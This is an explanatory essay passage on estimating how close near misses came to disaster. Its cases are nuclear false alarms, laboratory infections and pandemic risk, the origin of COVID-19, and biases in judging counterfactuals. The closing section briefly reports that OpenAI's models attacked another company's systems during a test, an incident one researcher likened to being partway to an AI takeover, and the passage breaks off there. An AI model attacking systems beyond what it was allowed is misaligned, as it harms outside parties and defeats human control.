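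### A hundred close calls to one disaster?

In *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses*, Turchin uses a ratio from industry to turn a count of near misses into a risk of disaster. Turchin cites industrial sources that give 50 to 100, 300, 600 and 3,000 near misses for every accident, and chooses 100, reasoning that most of the risk will come from the kind of danger that most readily turns into disaster. Turchin counts about one global near miss a year, including epidemics and international crises, and concludes that a global catastrophe could happen within 50 to 100 years.

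At one near miss a year and one disaster per 100, the risk is 1% a year, or 63% over a century. With 3,000 near misses per disaster, it is 3% over a century. A reader of the essay who also varied the number of near misses got anything from 63% to 0.21% a century, a 300-fold range. (The reader's 63% is really the expected number of disasters, 0.63, which implies a 47% chance of at least one.)

The ratio is also hard to apply to nuclear war because, like Heinrich's triangle, it assumes that near misses of different kinds turn into disasters equally often. Senate investigators counted roughly 98 false alarms a year. If each had carried a 1 in 100 chance of war, the chance of a decade without war would have been about 1 in 19,000, so most of them must have carried a far smaller risk. For the Cuban crisis, by contrast, Bundy's 1 in 100 is a low estimate.

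An analyst could keep the ratio of 1 in 100 by counting only serious events, but the answer would then depend on which events were counted. Turchin knew of between ten and 100 nuclear near misses. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of leading to war, the chance of no war would be 90% for ten events and 37% for 100, so Turchin reasonably infers that no observer selection effect is needed to explain the peace. But if there were really 500 near misses, most of them secret, the chance of no war would be under 1%, and the peace would be strong evidence that the ratio is wrong.

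The number of near misses survived does limit how high the average risk could plausibly have been. If there were 50 serious near misses and no war, an average chance of war above about 6% per event is unlikely, at the 95% confidence level. Averages of 1 in 20 and 1 in 20,000 both fit the record, and only a closer study of individual events can narrow that range.

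## How close have laboratory accidents come to causing a pandemic?

For a laboratory accident to cause a pandemic, a worker exposed to a virus has to catch it, leave the laboratory without anyone noticing the infection, and infect other people. The outbreak then has to grow faster than health workers can contain it. An analyst can estimate the risk by multiplying the probabilities of these steps, as engineers do for reactor accidents. Records provide some data on the early steps, and a simple model can estimate much of the rest.

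### How often workers catch what they study

American laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens must report releases to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* gives 639 reports from 2004 to 2010. Eleven of them, about 1 in 58, described an infected worker. None of the 11 died or infected anyone else, but none of the infections was viral, so they are weak evidence about influenza or SARS.

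Four of the 11 infections happened at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels of protection. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, divided those four by about 2,044 laboratory-years and got a rate of at least 0.2% a year for each laboratory. They also cite three infections in 634,500 hours of work in a US government institute's level 3 laboratories, or about one per 100 full-time years. For a laboratory with ten full-time workers, the first rate gives a 0.2% chance of an infection each year and the second about 10%. The rates differ partly because the institute counted hours people spent in level 3 laboratories, while the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other levels.

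Reviews of published cases find many more incidents. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, a 2026 review, cites a study that found 309 infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021, 69.3% of them associated with procedural errors by staff. All such counts are probably too low. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* found no complete list, partly because case reports depend on laboratories reporting their own incidents. *Zika Virus Infection During Research Vaccine Development*, which counted infections published from 2011 to 2020, left out those that researchers discovered only later, from antibodies in a worker's blood. It also left out surveys that could not match infections to their causes, which often remain unknown, according to *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific*.

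The kind of illness also affects whether a worker connects it to the laboratory. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases, six of them caused by *Salmonella* or *E. coli*. A worker with one of these gut infections has an obvious reason to suspect the laboratory, while someone with a mild cough may never do so.

Unreported infections make the infection rate look too low and the chance that an infection spreads look too high. Suppose laboratories report ten infections, one of which spread, when there were really 50. An infection that spreads usually comes to light, so the 40 missing ones probably went no further. The reported infection rate is then a fifth of the true rate, and the chance of spread appears to be 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 50. The two errors cancel if both numbers come from the same records, but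 not if an analyst takes the infection rate from reports and the chance of spread from a model, as Lipsitch and Inglesby did. Under-reporting then makes the final estimate too low.

### Why one infection often dies out

Most people who catch a disease like SARS or COVID-19 pass it to nobody, while a few infect many others. Epidemiologists describe this pattern with two numbers. R is the average number of people each infected person infects, and k measures how evenly infected people contribute to the spread. The smaller k is, the larger the share of infections caused by a few people. At k = 0.1, close to early estimates for COVID-19, about a tenth of infected people cause roughly 80% of the spread.

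Let q be the chance that an outbreak starting from one person dies out without any intervention. That happens only if every person infected by the first one also starts a chain that dies out, and each of those chains has the same chance q of doing so. Epidemiologists usually describe the number of people each person infects with a negative binomial distribution, which gives

q = (1 + R(1 − q)/k)^(−k)

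Since q appears on both sides, the easiest way to solve the equation is to guess a value, put it into the right-hand side and repeat with the result. With R = 2 and k = 0.1, a first guess of q = 0 gives 21^(−0.1), or 0.74, the chance that the first person infects nobody. Putting 0.74 back in gives 0.83, the chance that the outbreak has ended by the second round of infections. Repeating the calculation gives values that settle at about 0.89. An outbreak that starts with one person therefore has only an 11% chance of taking off, even though each person infects two others on average.

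| How evenly people spread the disease (R = 2) | First person infects nobody | Outbreak dies out |
|---|---|---|
| A few people cause most of the spread (k = 0.1) | 74% | 89% |
| Moderately uneven (k = 1) | 33% | 50% |
| Everyone equally likely to infect others (k very large) | 14% | 20% |

A chain with R below 1 always dies out, as in the simulated reruns of South Korea's MERS outbreak, so isolating patients can work even if it doesn't stop every infection. If several people start separate outbreaks, all of them have to die out. With six infected people and an 89% chance of each outbreak dying out, the chance that all six do is 0.89^6, or about 50%.

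### The SARS infections of 2003 and 2004

The SARS epidemic of 2003 killed nearly 800 people and ended that July. Over the next ten months, six people caught the virus in laboratories: one in Singapore, one in Taiwan and four at an institute in Beijing.

In Singapore, a student caught SARS from contaminated samples of another virus. In Taiwan, a scientist cleaned up spilled waste in a laboratory at biosafety level 4, the highest level, and travelled to a conference in Singapore before falling ill. Neither infected anyone else. Two researchers in Beijing fell ill in February 2004, but it took later blood tests to show that they had had SARS. Two more fell ill that spring. Investigators traced the Beijing outbreak to virus that researchers had taken out of the high-containment laboratory, believing they had killed it.

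One of the two researchers who fell ill in the spring was a graduate student whose symptoms began in late March. She travelled by train between Beijing and Anhui province and infected her mother, who died, and a hospital nurse, who infected five more people. The authorities announced the outbreak on April 22, about four weeks after the student's first symptoms, and put about 1,000 contacts under observation. The outbreak ended at nine cases.

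The table applies the formula to the student's chain of infection, using R = 2 and k = 0.1 for illustration.

| Reference moment | People who could start new chains | Chance that the outbreak takes off if nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| The student has caught the virus | 1 | 11% |
| Her mother and the nurse have caught it | 2 | 21% |
| The nurse's five contacts have caught it | 5 | 44% |
| Isolation has reduced R to below 1 | 5 | 0 |

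The 44% overstates the chance of a pandemic, because the authorities intervened. SARS patients are most infectious in their second week of illness, so hospitals have time to isolate them, and isolation had ended an epidemic of about 8,000 cases the year before. If control had a 1 in 20 chance of failing, the chance of a new epidemic when the five contacts caught the virus was about 2%. If control had a 1 in 200 chance of failing, the chance of an epidemic was about 0.2%. There is little evidence on how often control fails, because SARS has caused only one large epidemic.

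The record looks worse on the other steps. All six infected people left their laboratories without anyone knowing they had the virus. Four of them worked at the same institute, so the six cases are not independent, but they give little support for assuming that laboratories usually notice infections. Five of the six probably infected nobody, which roughly fits the formula's 74%.

In December 2014, someone at the CDC mixed up live and inactivated samples, and a technician may have handled live Ebola virus in a laboratory not equipped for it. The CDC monitored the technician for 21 days, the longest that Ebola normally takes to cause symptoms, and the technician never fell ill. The accident was a frightening near miss for the technician, but it did not come close to causing a pandemic. Ebola spreads through the body fluids of people who are already sick, and doctors were watching the technician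 for the first symptom, so R would almost certainly have been below 1 even if the technician had been infected. The same mix-up with an easily transmitted influenza virus would have been far more dangerous.

### Two estimates for influenza research

In 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier, of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced that he had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for such work. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, who ran a centre for health security, supported the pause with a short calculation.

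They multiplied the 0.2% yearly chance of an infection by the chance that one infection would spread around the world. One simulation put that chance at 10% to 20%, and simpler models gave 5% to 60%. Using the wider range, they estimated a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that a laboratory does this work. They assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world's 7 billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected, which comes to 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. The paper gives 2 million to 1.4 billion, but the lower figure looks like a mistake. They put the expected toll at 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

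Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, objected that this ignored the precautions in his laboratory. No one in the US data had caught a virus in 70,000 person-years, so he started from a rate of less than 1 infection per 70,000 person-years. He then reduced it tenfold for airtight cabinets, training and work in pairs, about threefold for vaccination, and fivefold for antiviral drugs after an exposure. The resulting rate was less than 1 infection per 10 million person-years.

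He began with the same 5% to 60% for the chance that an infection spreads. He divided that range by 100 because vaccinated and treated workers would shed less virus, by another 100 because the laboratory would quarantine them, and by 2 because the virus had adapted to ferrets. He concluded that, with ten people using the laboratory, an infection would spread to others less than once in 33 billion years.

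| For one laboratory with ten workers | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infection per year | 0.2% | 1 in a million | 2,000 |
| Chance that an infection spreads | 5% to 60% | 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 33,000 | 20,000 |
| Both steps together, per year | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion | 40 million |

Most of the disagreement is about the chance of spread, and almost all of that part comes from Fouchier's two factors of 100. Quarantine and prompt antiviral treatment can work only if someone notices the exposure. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, and both factors apply in full to the other nine, they reduce the average chance of spread only tenfold, not 10,000-fold, and Fouchier's final estimate rises about 1,000-fold.

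In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) argued that Fouchier had used arbitrary round factors to lower his risk estimate. They thought vaccination and drugs might reduce shedding by a factor of 5 to 8, and only if staff detected the infection in time and the drugs worked on the altered virus. They also argued that Fouchier had counted some protection twice, since many workers in the US data were already vaccinated or treated. Those data included no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years. When no events have been observed, the usual upper limit on the rate is 3 divided by the number of years observed. Here that is 0.15% per laboratory-year, not much below their original estimate of 0.2%.

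Precautions can also fail together. In all three accidents that the CDC reported in 2014, workers sent material out of a high-containment laboratory without realising that it was dangerous, much as researchers in Beijing had done. Vaccinating the team in Rotterdam doesn't protect an unvaccinated person who opens a mislabelled tube elsewhere. If 1 in 100 of the infections in Fouchier's starting rate bypassed all his safeguards in this way, his estimate would be about 14,000 times too low.

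Even then, the estimate would be roughly 3,000 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. Their infection rate describes ordinary level 3 laboratories and is probably too high for one with airtight cabinets. They also assumed that the virus would spread between people, though nobody knew whether it would. In their reply, they suggested that if only a quarter of such viruses were dangerous to humans, the risk would be a quarter of their estimate, which they still considered exceptionally high. The true figure for Rotterdam probably lay between the two estimates, but no laboratory has operated long enough to show where.

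### The influenza of 1977

In 1977 an H1N1 influenza virus appeared in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world, 20 years after H1N1 had disappeared from humans. It mostly affected people under about 25, who had never been exposed to H1N1. Its genes closely matched those of strains from around 1950.

Influenza viruses change every year, so the match is strong evidence that someone had kept this one in a freezer. Suppose an analyst starts out 95% confident in a natural origin, and estimates the chance of such a close match at 1 in 1,000 if the virus had been spreading in nature and 1 in 2 if it came from storage. By Bayes' rule, the analyst should then be about 96% confident that it came from storage.

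If the virus came from storage, a laboratory worker may have caught it, or researchers may have given it to volunteers in a vaccine trial. Fouchier points out that scientists of the time tested both weakened and ordinary strains on people, and he concludes that nobody knows what happened. A trial would have infected many people at once, making an outbreak more likely. With R = 2 and k = 1, one infected worker has a 50% chance of starting an outbreak, while 20 infected volunteers are almost certain to start one. This favours a trial by only two to one, which isn't enough to settle the question.

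The 1977 pandemic is therefore poor evidence about how often workers in modern laboratories catch viruses, but much better evidence about the last step, because it shows that an influenza virus from a freezer can spread around the world.

### The origin of COVID-19

The first known cases of COVID-19 appeared in December 2019 in Wuhan, a Chinese city with a market that sold live wild animals and an institute that studied bat coronaviruses. The virus may have reached people from animals or through a research accident.

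Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2024), in *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, surveyed 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other specialists in 47 countries. On average, respondents gave a natural origin a probability of 77% and a research accident 21%. The median for a natural origin was 90%. A quarter of respondents put it above 95%, but about a fifth thought some other origin at least as likely, and five respondents put a natural origin at 10% or less. Only 15% of the experts invited took part, and the survey excluded countries such as China, so the average may not represent the whole field.

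Superforecasters gave almost the same answer. In Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Origins of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), 54 of them gave a natural origin a 74% chance and a research accident 25% after ten weeks of discussion. Ten of the 54 thought an accident was the most likely cause.

Some intelligence agencies, however, lean towards a laboratory origin for Covid-19. According to BBC's *German spy agency 'believed Covid likely started in lab'*, German newspapers revealed in 2025 that Germany's foreign intelligence service had put the chance of a laboratory accident at 80% to 90% in 2020. In the United States, ProPublica reports, the FBI favoured a laboratory incident with moderate confidence and the Energy Department with low confidence, for different reasons. HealthDay's *CIA Now Backs Lab Leak Theory for COVID-19, but Confidence Remains Low* reports that the CIA reached the same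 conclusion in January 2025, also with low confidence and without new intelligence.

These confidence levels are not probabilities. According to CP24's *CIA believes COVID-19 likely originated from a lab* (2025), low confidence suggests the evidence is deficient, inconclusive or contradictory. An agency that thinks an accident is 55% likely and one that thinks it is 90% likely could both report it as "more likely" with low confidence. In June 2026 the US director of national intelligence released more documents and asserted that the virus came from a laboratory, without giving a probability. According to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe*, the accompanying press release claimed more than the documents appear to show.

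The World Health Organization's advisory group of 27 scientists reported in June 2025 that the weight of the available evidence suggested a natural origin for COVID-19, either directly from bats or through another animal. The group could not rule out a laboratory accident because it had not received much of the information it needed, including hundreds of genetic sequences from patients that WHO had requested from China. Twenty-three of the group's original members repeat in *COVID's origins* (Venter, Manuguerra and colleagues, 2026) that there can be no certainty without more data.

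People can draw opposite conclusions from the same facts because they disagree about how likely each fact would be under each explanation. The molecular biologist Richard Ebright, in testimony to the US Senate (Ebright (2024)), argued that the pandemic's start in the city with the largest collection of SARS-related bat viruses is strong evidence for a laboratory origin. The evolutionary biologist Michael Worobey emphasises that the earliest known cases clustered around the market. In Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026), he puts the chance that the virus came from a laboratory and this clustering was a coincidence at 1 in 10,000.

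Critics reply that investigators may have looked hardest for cases near the market. Because a few people can spread the virus to many others, it could also have escaped from a laboratory unnoticed and caused its first visible cluster in a crowded place. But the market was one of many crowded places in Wuhan, and researchers found genetic traces of the virus and of susceptible animals in the same part of the market.

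The table shows how two analysts might combine this evidence. The numbers are invented, and each row multiplies the odds from the rows above.

| Evidence | Analyst who trusts the map of early cases | Analyst who doubts it |
|---|---|---|
| Past pandemics | 20 to 1 for a natural origin | 20 to 1 for a natural origin |
| The outbreak began in Wuhan | 10 to 1 for an accident | 50 to 1 for an accident |
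| Early known cases clustered around the market | 100 to 1 for a natural origin | 3 to 1 for a natural origin |
| Chinese officials withheld data | No effect | 3 to 1 for an accident |
| Probability of a natural origin | 99.5% | 29% |

If the doubter accepted 100 to 1 for the market cluster and changed nothing else, the probability of a natural origin would rise from 29% to 93%. The superforecasters mostly agreed about the first row but often disagreed about the last piece of evidence. Some thought an authoritarian government would behave secretively in any crisis, while others saw signs of a cover-up.

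Because the origin of COVID-19 is uncertain, estimates of how often research causes pandemics should count it as a fraction of a research-related pandemic, instead of zero or one. That fraction is 0.21 using the experts' average probability, or 0.25 using the superforecasters'. In Ackerman's survey, 42% of the experts said proof that an accident caused COVID-19 would make them think a research accident more likely to cause the next pandemic.

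## Why do informed people disagree, and can their estimates be checked?

In Ackerman's survey on the origin of COVID-19, some specialists put the probability of a natural origin above 95% and others put it at 10% or less. Such gaps have five main sources. The table gives an example of each, based mostly on illustrative probabilities.

| Source of disagreement | Example | Gap between the estimates |
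|---|---|---|
| Reference moment | The chance that flight 759 would hit another airplane, judged at departure or at 100 ft | 5,000-fold |
| Event counted | Samotsvety's forecasts of nuclear use in Ukraine and of a wider nuclear war | 10-fold |
| Trust in testimony | How likely B-59's captain and officers were to call off a launch | 25-fold |
| Independence of barriers | Whether 1 in 100 infections in Fouchier's laboratory would bypass every safeguard | 14,000-fold |
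| Prior beliefs about leaders and systems | Whether Soviet commanders in 1983 were calm or afraid | 30-fold |

The first two gaps disappear once both sides state what they are measuring. Evidence such as a second witness or a record of how often safeguards fail together can narrow the next two. Prior beliefs are the hardest to deal with, because they influence how people read the evidence. Psychologists have studied this and other errors in judging past events.

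### Knowing how it ended

Anyone who estimates the danger of a past near miss already knows that it ended safely. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a known outcome as having been more predictable than it was. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, gave students in Israel short accounts of unfamiliar events and asked them how probable each of four possible endings was. One account described a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Students who were not told the result gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Students told that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those not told the result.

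Fischhoff repeated the test with other events and made 24 comparisons. The reported ending seemed more likely in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points, and its judged odds roughly doubled. Some of that shift could be reasonable, since an ending is evidence about the forces that produced it. But when he asked a new group to answer as if they did not know the ending, the shift was still 9.2 points. Other students who tried to guess the answers of people who hadn't been told the ending were off by 8.7 points.

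FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page that tracks replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the work, with 890 participants, and two failed attempts. The size of the bias is therefore uncertain.

If knowing an outcome doubles the odds people assign to it, an analyst who gave the Cuban crisis a one in three chance of war beforehand would put it at only 20% afterwards. The effect might be smaller, because Fischhoff found that expected endings shifted judgements less than unexpected ones, and this analyst expected peace. After an accident, the bias works the other way and makes the earlier warnings look more obvious than they were.

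People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various outcomes were. Weeks or months later, those people remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. Participants in the Cuban missile crisis who recalled their odds years later may have made the same error, so an estimate written down at the time is more reliable.

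### Theories about how the world works

In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), the political psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow found that professional observers of world politics were more likely to reject claims of historical close calls if they were strongly committed to a general theory and preferred settled explanations. A close call threatens such a theory because it implies that an outcome the theory explains could easily have been different.

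*What's So Different About a Counterfactual?* (Lebow, 2000) describes one way these experts defended their theories. They accepted the imagined change but argued that later events would have put history back on course. For example, someone who believes in nuclear deterrence might grant that Savitsky could have fired his torpedo but argue that Kennedy and Khrushchev would still have stopped short of war.

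Discounting a close call isn't necessarily bias. An expert with good evidence that leaders fear nuclear war should not drop that view because of one alarming story. But explaining away every close call is a problem, because then no event could count against the view. Experts could guard against this by saying in advance what kind of close call would change their minds.

### When the parts add up to more than the whole

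Tetlock and Lebow also tested whether experts would change their judgements without learning anything new about what had happened. They asked one group how inevitable the outcome of the Cuban missile crisis had been. A second group first saw three points at which the crisis might have taken a different turn, and a third group also saw three arguments for why each turn was plausible. Experts who saw more of this material judged the outcome less inevitable.

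In another experiment, experts estimated when some kind of peaceful ending had become inevitable, and when all the more violent endings had become impossible. Logically, the two answers should be the same, but the experts saw much more room for a different outcome when asked about the violent endings.

Such answers can break the rules of probability, as the table shows with an invented expert judging the crisis as it stood on October 27.

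| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How likely was a peaceful ending? | 80% |
| How likely was war? | 20% |
| How likely was war after an American air strike? | 12% |
| How likely was war after a clash at sea? | 9% |
| How likely was war after a Soviet move against Berlin? | 7% |
| How likely was war after a stray flight or a false alarm? | 6% |
| How likely was war after a Soviet commander in Cuba acted alone? | 6% |

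The first two answers add up to 100%. But if the five kinds of war don't overlap, the answers for them add up to 40%. Adding the 80% for peace gives 120%, so at least one of the answers must be wrong.

The total grows because people judge how likely a description is by the reasons that come to mind. Asked about "war", the expert thinks of an air strike and perhaps a clash at sea. The longer list reminds the expert of Berlin and the false alarm, and the expert gives each a few points without taking them from anything else. Vivid stories have a similar effect. Lebow describes an experiment in which people read imagined futures for patients who had finished therapy. They judged those futures more likely than other people did, even after learning that the stories were entirely hypothetical.

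Dividing each answer by the total makes the numbers add up to 100% and puts war at 33% (40 ÷ 120). But the expert could also list five ways the crisis might have ended peacefully. If those added up to 120%, the same correction would put war at 25% (40 ÷ 160). So the corrected answer depends on which outcomes the expert broke down, and we can't tell from it whether the original 20% was too low because the expert had forgotten some dangers, or whether the 40% was too high.

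Breaking a single path to disaster into more steps tends to lower the estimate. Lebow notes that five steps with a 50% chance each have a combined chance of only about 3%, and eight have less than 1%. Analysts who split a 50% step in two must therefore give each new step a probability of about 71%, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. If they leave both at 50%, they halve the estimate even though the danger hasn't changed. Listing many separate routes to disaster can easily make the estimate too high instead.

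### "Almost happened" and "was avoided"

Near misses can also make people take more risk. In the first study in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA staff rated the manager of a space mission that had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. They gave the lucky manager ratings close to the successful manager's and well above those of the manager whose mission failed.

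Researchers asked people to decide whether a Mars rover should drive on through a dust storm that had a 40% chance of wrecking its wheels. They told only one group that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About three-quarters of that group chose to drive on, compared with 13% of the others.

Past luck can be fair evidence of safety, as the 80 years without a nuclear war are. But Dillon and Tinsley attribute the bolder choices to the risk people feel rather than the risk they calculate. A 40% risk bothered people less once they knew the rover had survived it before.

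How people interpret a near miss can reverse its effect on the risks they take later. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risk the next time, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The pattern held for hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling.

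"The collision was avoided" and "the collision almost happened" can both be true of the same event. The first draws attention to the barrier that worked and suggests that it will work again, while the second draws attention to the one further step needed for a collision, which is easy to imagine. Neither gives a probability, so a list of the barriers that remained and how often each one fails is more useful to readers of an incident report.

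People may also differ in whether they tend to see near misses as signs of vulnerability or of resilience. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a questionnaire, developed with 298 respondents, that measures this tendency. Two analysts with the same evidence could therefore disagree partly because of temperament.

Organisations can make the same mistake as individuals. Corcoran calls many of the space shuttle flights before the Challenger and Columbia disasters "secret" near misses. Hot gas had leaked past seals, or foam had struck the shuttle, but nobody recognised these as warnings.

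### What makes a counterfactual sound

An estimate of a near miss depends on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. In 1996 Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for judging such claims. *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (Virmajoki, 2020) discusses each of them. The last column applies the criteria to flight 759.

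| Criterion | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | State exactly what changes and what follows | The crew adds power five seconds later and the airplane hits an airliner |
| Logical consistency | The change must not undermine the reasoning that leads to the result | A crew that has fallen asleep cannot also obey the controller at once |
| Historical consistency | Alter as few known facts as possible | Delay one radio call instead of replacing the crew |
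| Theoretical consistency | Rely on well-established theory | Work out the descent from the physics of flight |
| Statistical consistency | Rely on well-established statistics | Use data on how often tired crews miss warnings |
| Projectability | Rely on principles that make testable predictions about other cases | Crews in a simulator should react in a similar way |

The philosopher Jon Elster thought the economic historian Robert Fogel broke the second rule. Fogel had argued that the US economy would have grown almost as fast in the 19th century without railways, partly because Americans would have invented the car engine sooner. Elster replied that a country able to build cars would also have built railways.

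The answer to a counterfactual question can depend on the details of the imagined change. Virmajoki asks what he would have eaten if there had been no oatmeal in the kitchen. If his children had finished it, he would have eaten bread, but if he had not gone shopping, there would probably have been no bread either. Similarly, "if Petrov had not been on duty" is incomplete until someone says which officer would have replaced him.

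Lebow thinks some of the criteria ask too much of historians, because there are no established laws of international politics for a counterfactual to fit. He also warns that changing one past event can change others. If Richard Nixon had won the 1960 election, which he narrowly lost to Kennedy, he might well have bombed the missile sites in Cuba. But he might also have sent American forces to rescue the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, and if they had overthrown Castro, there would have been no communist Cuba to put missiles in.

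Tetlock and Belkin's criteria are therefore easier to meet for an airplane than for a president. Virmajoki responds by accepting several theories and working out the possible histories under each. An analyst does much the same by calculating one probability assuming calm Soviet commanders and another assuming frightened ones, then weighting them.

### Ways to test an estimate

People can assign the wrong probability even to a counterfactual that meets all six criteria. Fischhoff asked who could refute an estimate of zero, 7% or 98.6% for the chance of thermonuclear war in the 1960s. He concluded that only an estimate of 100% was certainly wrong. Four methods partly get around this problem, each by testing something other than the single estimate.

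Tetlock said in Edge (2015) that his forecasting tournaments showed researchers can measure how accurate people's probabilities are for real events. A common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, and lower scores are better.

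Scoring forecasts against outcomes works well for ordinary probabilities but badly for tiny ones. Someone who says 50% when the true chance is 60% worsens their expected score by 0.01. Someone who says 1% when the true chance is 0.1% worsens it by only 0.00008, although their estimate is ten times too high. To show that a forecaster's "1 in 1,000" is too high, a researcher would need about 3,000 such forecasts with no event among them. A good score is therefore a reason to trust someone's judgement in general, but it is little evidence that they can tell 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000.

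Ordinary tournaments also can't score claims about what would have happened. Researchers can score such claims in simulated worlds, which they can run again with one thing changed. In the FOCUS programme, run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, hundreds of people made predictions about complex simulations. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) applies the idea to AI forecasters, using the strategy game Freeciv. The forecaster reads a report on the state of the game and predicts what comes next, and the researchers then continue the game. They can also run a second version with an altered starting point or collect examples of rare outcomes. Such tests measure skill at counterfactual reasoning directly, but a game has fixed rules, and researchers can learn little from it about how a submarine captain behaves under stress.

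**Comparing sums with accident counts.** An analyst can add up a set of estimated probabilities and compare the total with the number of disasters that occurred, as with the reactor precursors. A record with few or no disasters, such as the 80 years without a nuclear war, can rule out the highest estimates but barely helps to tell the lower ones apart. The comparison also can't show which estimate in the set is wrong.

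One way to test estimates is to hide the outcome from the judges. They could read files on unfamiliar incidents, some of which ended in accidents and some harmlessly, with each file stopping at the reference moment. If accidents were no more common among the files they rated most dangerous than among the rest, their ratings would have no predictive value. This is probably the best available test for aviation and industry, which have many obscure cases of both kinds. It can't be used for the Cuban missile crisis, because judges already know how it ended.

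The person who prepares the files must also not know how the incident ended. Fischhoff's students rated how much each fact in the Gurkha account mattered, on a seven-point scale. Students who had read that the British won gave a score of 5.78 to the fact that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses, while those who had read that the Gurkhas won gave it 4.11. Someone who knows how an incident ended may similarly choose the facts that seem important in light of the ending, and so reveal it.

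Newly opened archives can test the beliefs behind an estimate. According to Lebow, evidence from the Gorbachev era suggested that Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba secretly because he overestimated Kennedy's resolve and feared that the US Navy would stop the ships. Former Kennedy officials and many scholars had long believed that he sent them because he doubted Kennedy's resolve, and that a firmer president would have deterred him. Anyone whose estimate rested on that older belief now had a reason to change it.

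This test would be stronger if analysts wrote down, before an archive opened, what they expected it to contain and how each possible finding would change their estimate. Otherwise they can interpret any document as support for what they already thought. Archives may also leave leaders' motives unclear. Lebow and a colleague searched archives in four countries and interviewed former officials, but found no hard evidence of the motives for some of Kennedy's and Khrushchev's key decisions. They suspect Khrushchev himself was never sure of his motives.

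### Are the numbers only opinions?

Some historians object to any estimate of what might have happened. A. J. P. Taylor wrote that "a historian should never deal in speculation about what did not happen", and E. H. Carr dismissed counterfactuals as a parlour game. The usual reply, which Tetlock credits to Fogel, is that any claim about causes implies a counterfactual. For example, the claim that Kennedy's restraint prevented a war implies that there might have been one without it. Lebow points out that Carr himself used a counterfactual when he suggested that Stalin had hijacked the Russian Revolution and that socialism would otherwise have developed differently.

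A more modest sceptic accepts counterfactuals but thinks that putting a number on one only disguises an opinion. Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021), in *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, answer that rough numbers are still useful to policymakers, and that the best forecasters have given well-calibrated probabilities for real events and in simulated worlds. This is a good answer for probabilities such as 20% or 70%, but a weaker one for 1 in 1,000, where nobody has a long enough record to show calibration.

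Scoblic and his colleagues also suggest a test that does not require knowing the truth about the past. They ask how much a different past would change an analyst's view of the present and future. From interviews with 15 experts and other writings, they estimated what four schools of thought on China would forecast. For the school most worried about China, they estimated a 39% chance that China would lash out militarily within ten years, falling only to 32% if the United States had pressed Taiwan to prepare its defences better. They inferred these numbers themselves, so the experts might not accept them.

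The same question could help with near misses. Suppose two analysts disagree about Able Archer, and each says how their forecast of nuclear war over the next decade would change if the other were right. If both forecasts would barely change, the dispute matters to historians but not to a government planning for that decade. If either would change a lot, the government has good reason to pay for more archival research.

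Sceptics are right that a probability estimate for a single near miss is still an opinion, but it can be checked in ways that a phrase like "terrifyingly close" cannot. The probabilities of all the outcomes must add up to 100%, estimates for many near misses must together fit the number of disasters that occurred, and critics can see which step to dispute.

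## How close did the AI incidents of 2026 come to something much worse?

Two AI incidents in 2026 drew alarming descriptions from people close to them. A US intelligence analyst used a chatbot to write a false report about a Chinese ship, and an anonymous source told CNN that it "almost started a war". In the other incident, OpenAI's models attacked another company's systems during a test. Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher who helped investigate, wrote that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. In both cases, much more is public about what happened than about what else would have had to happen to cause a war or a takeover.

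### A false report about a Chinese ship

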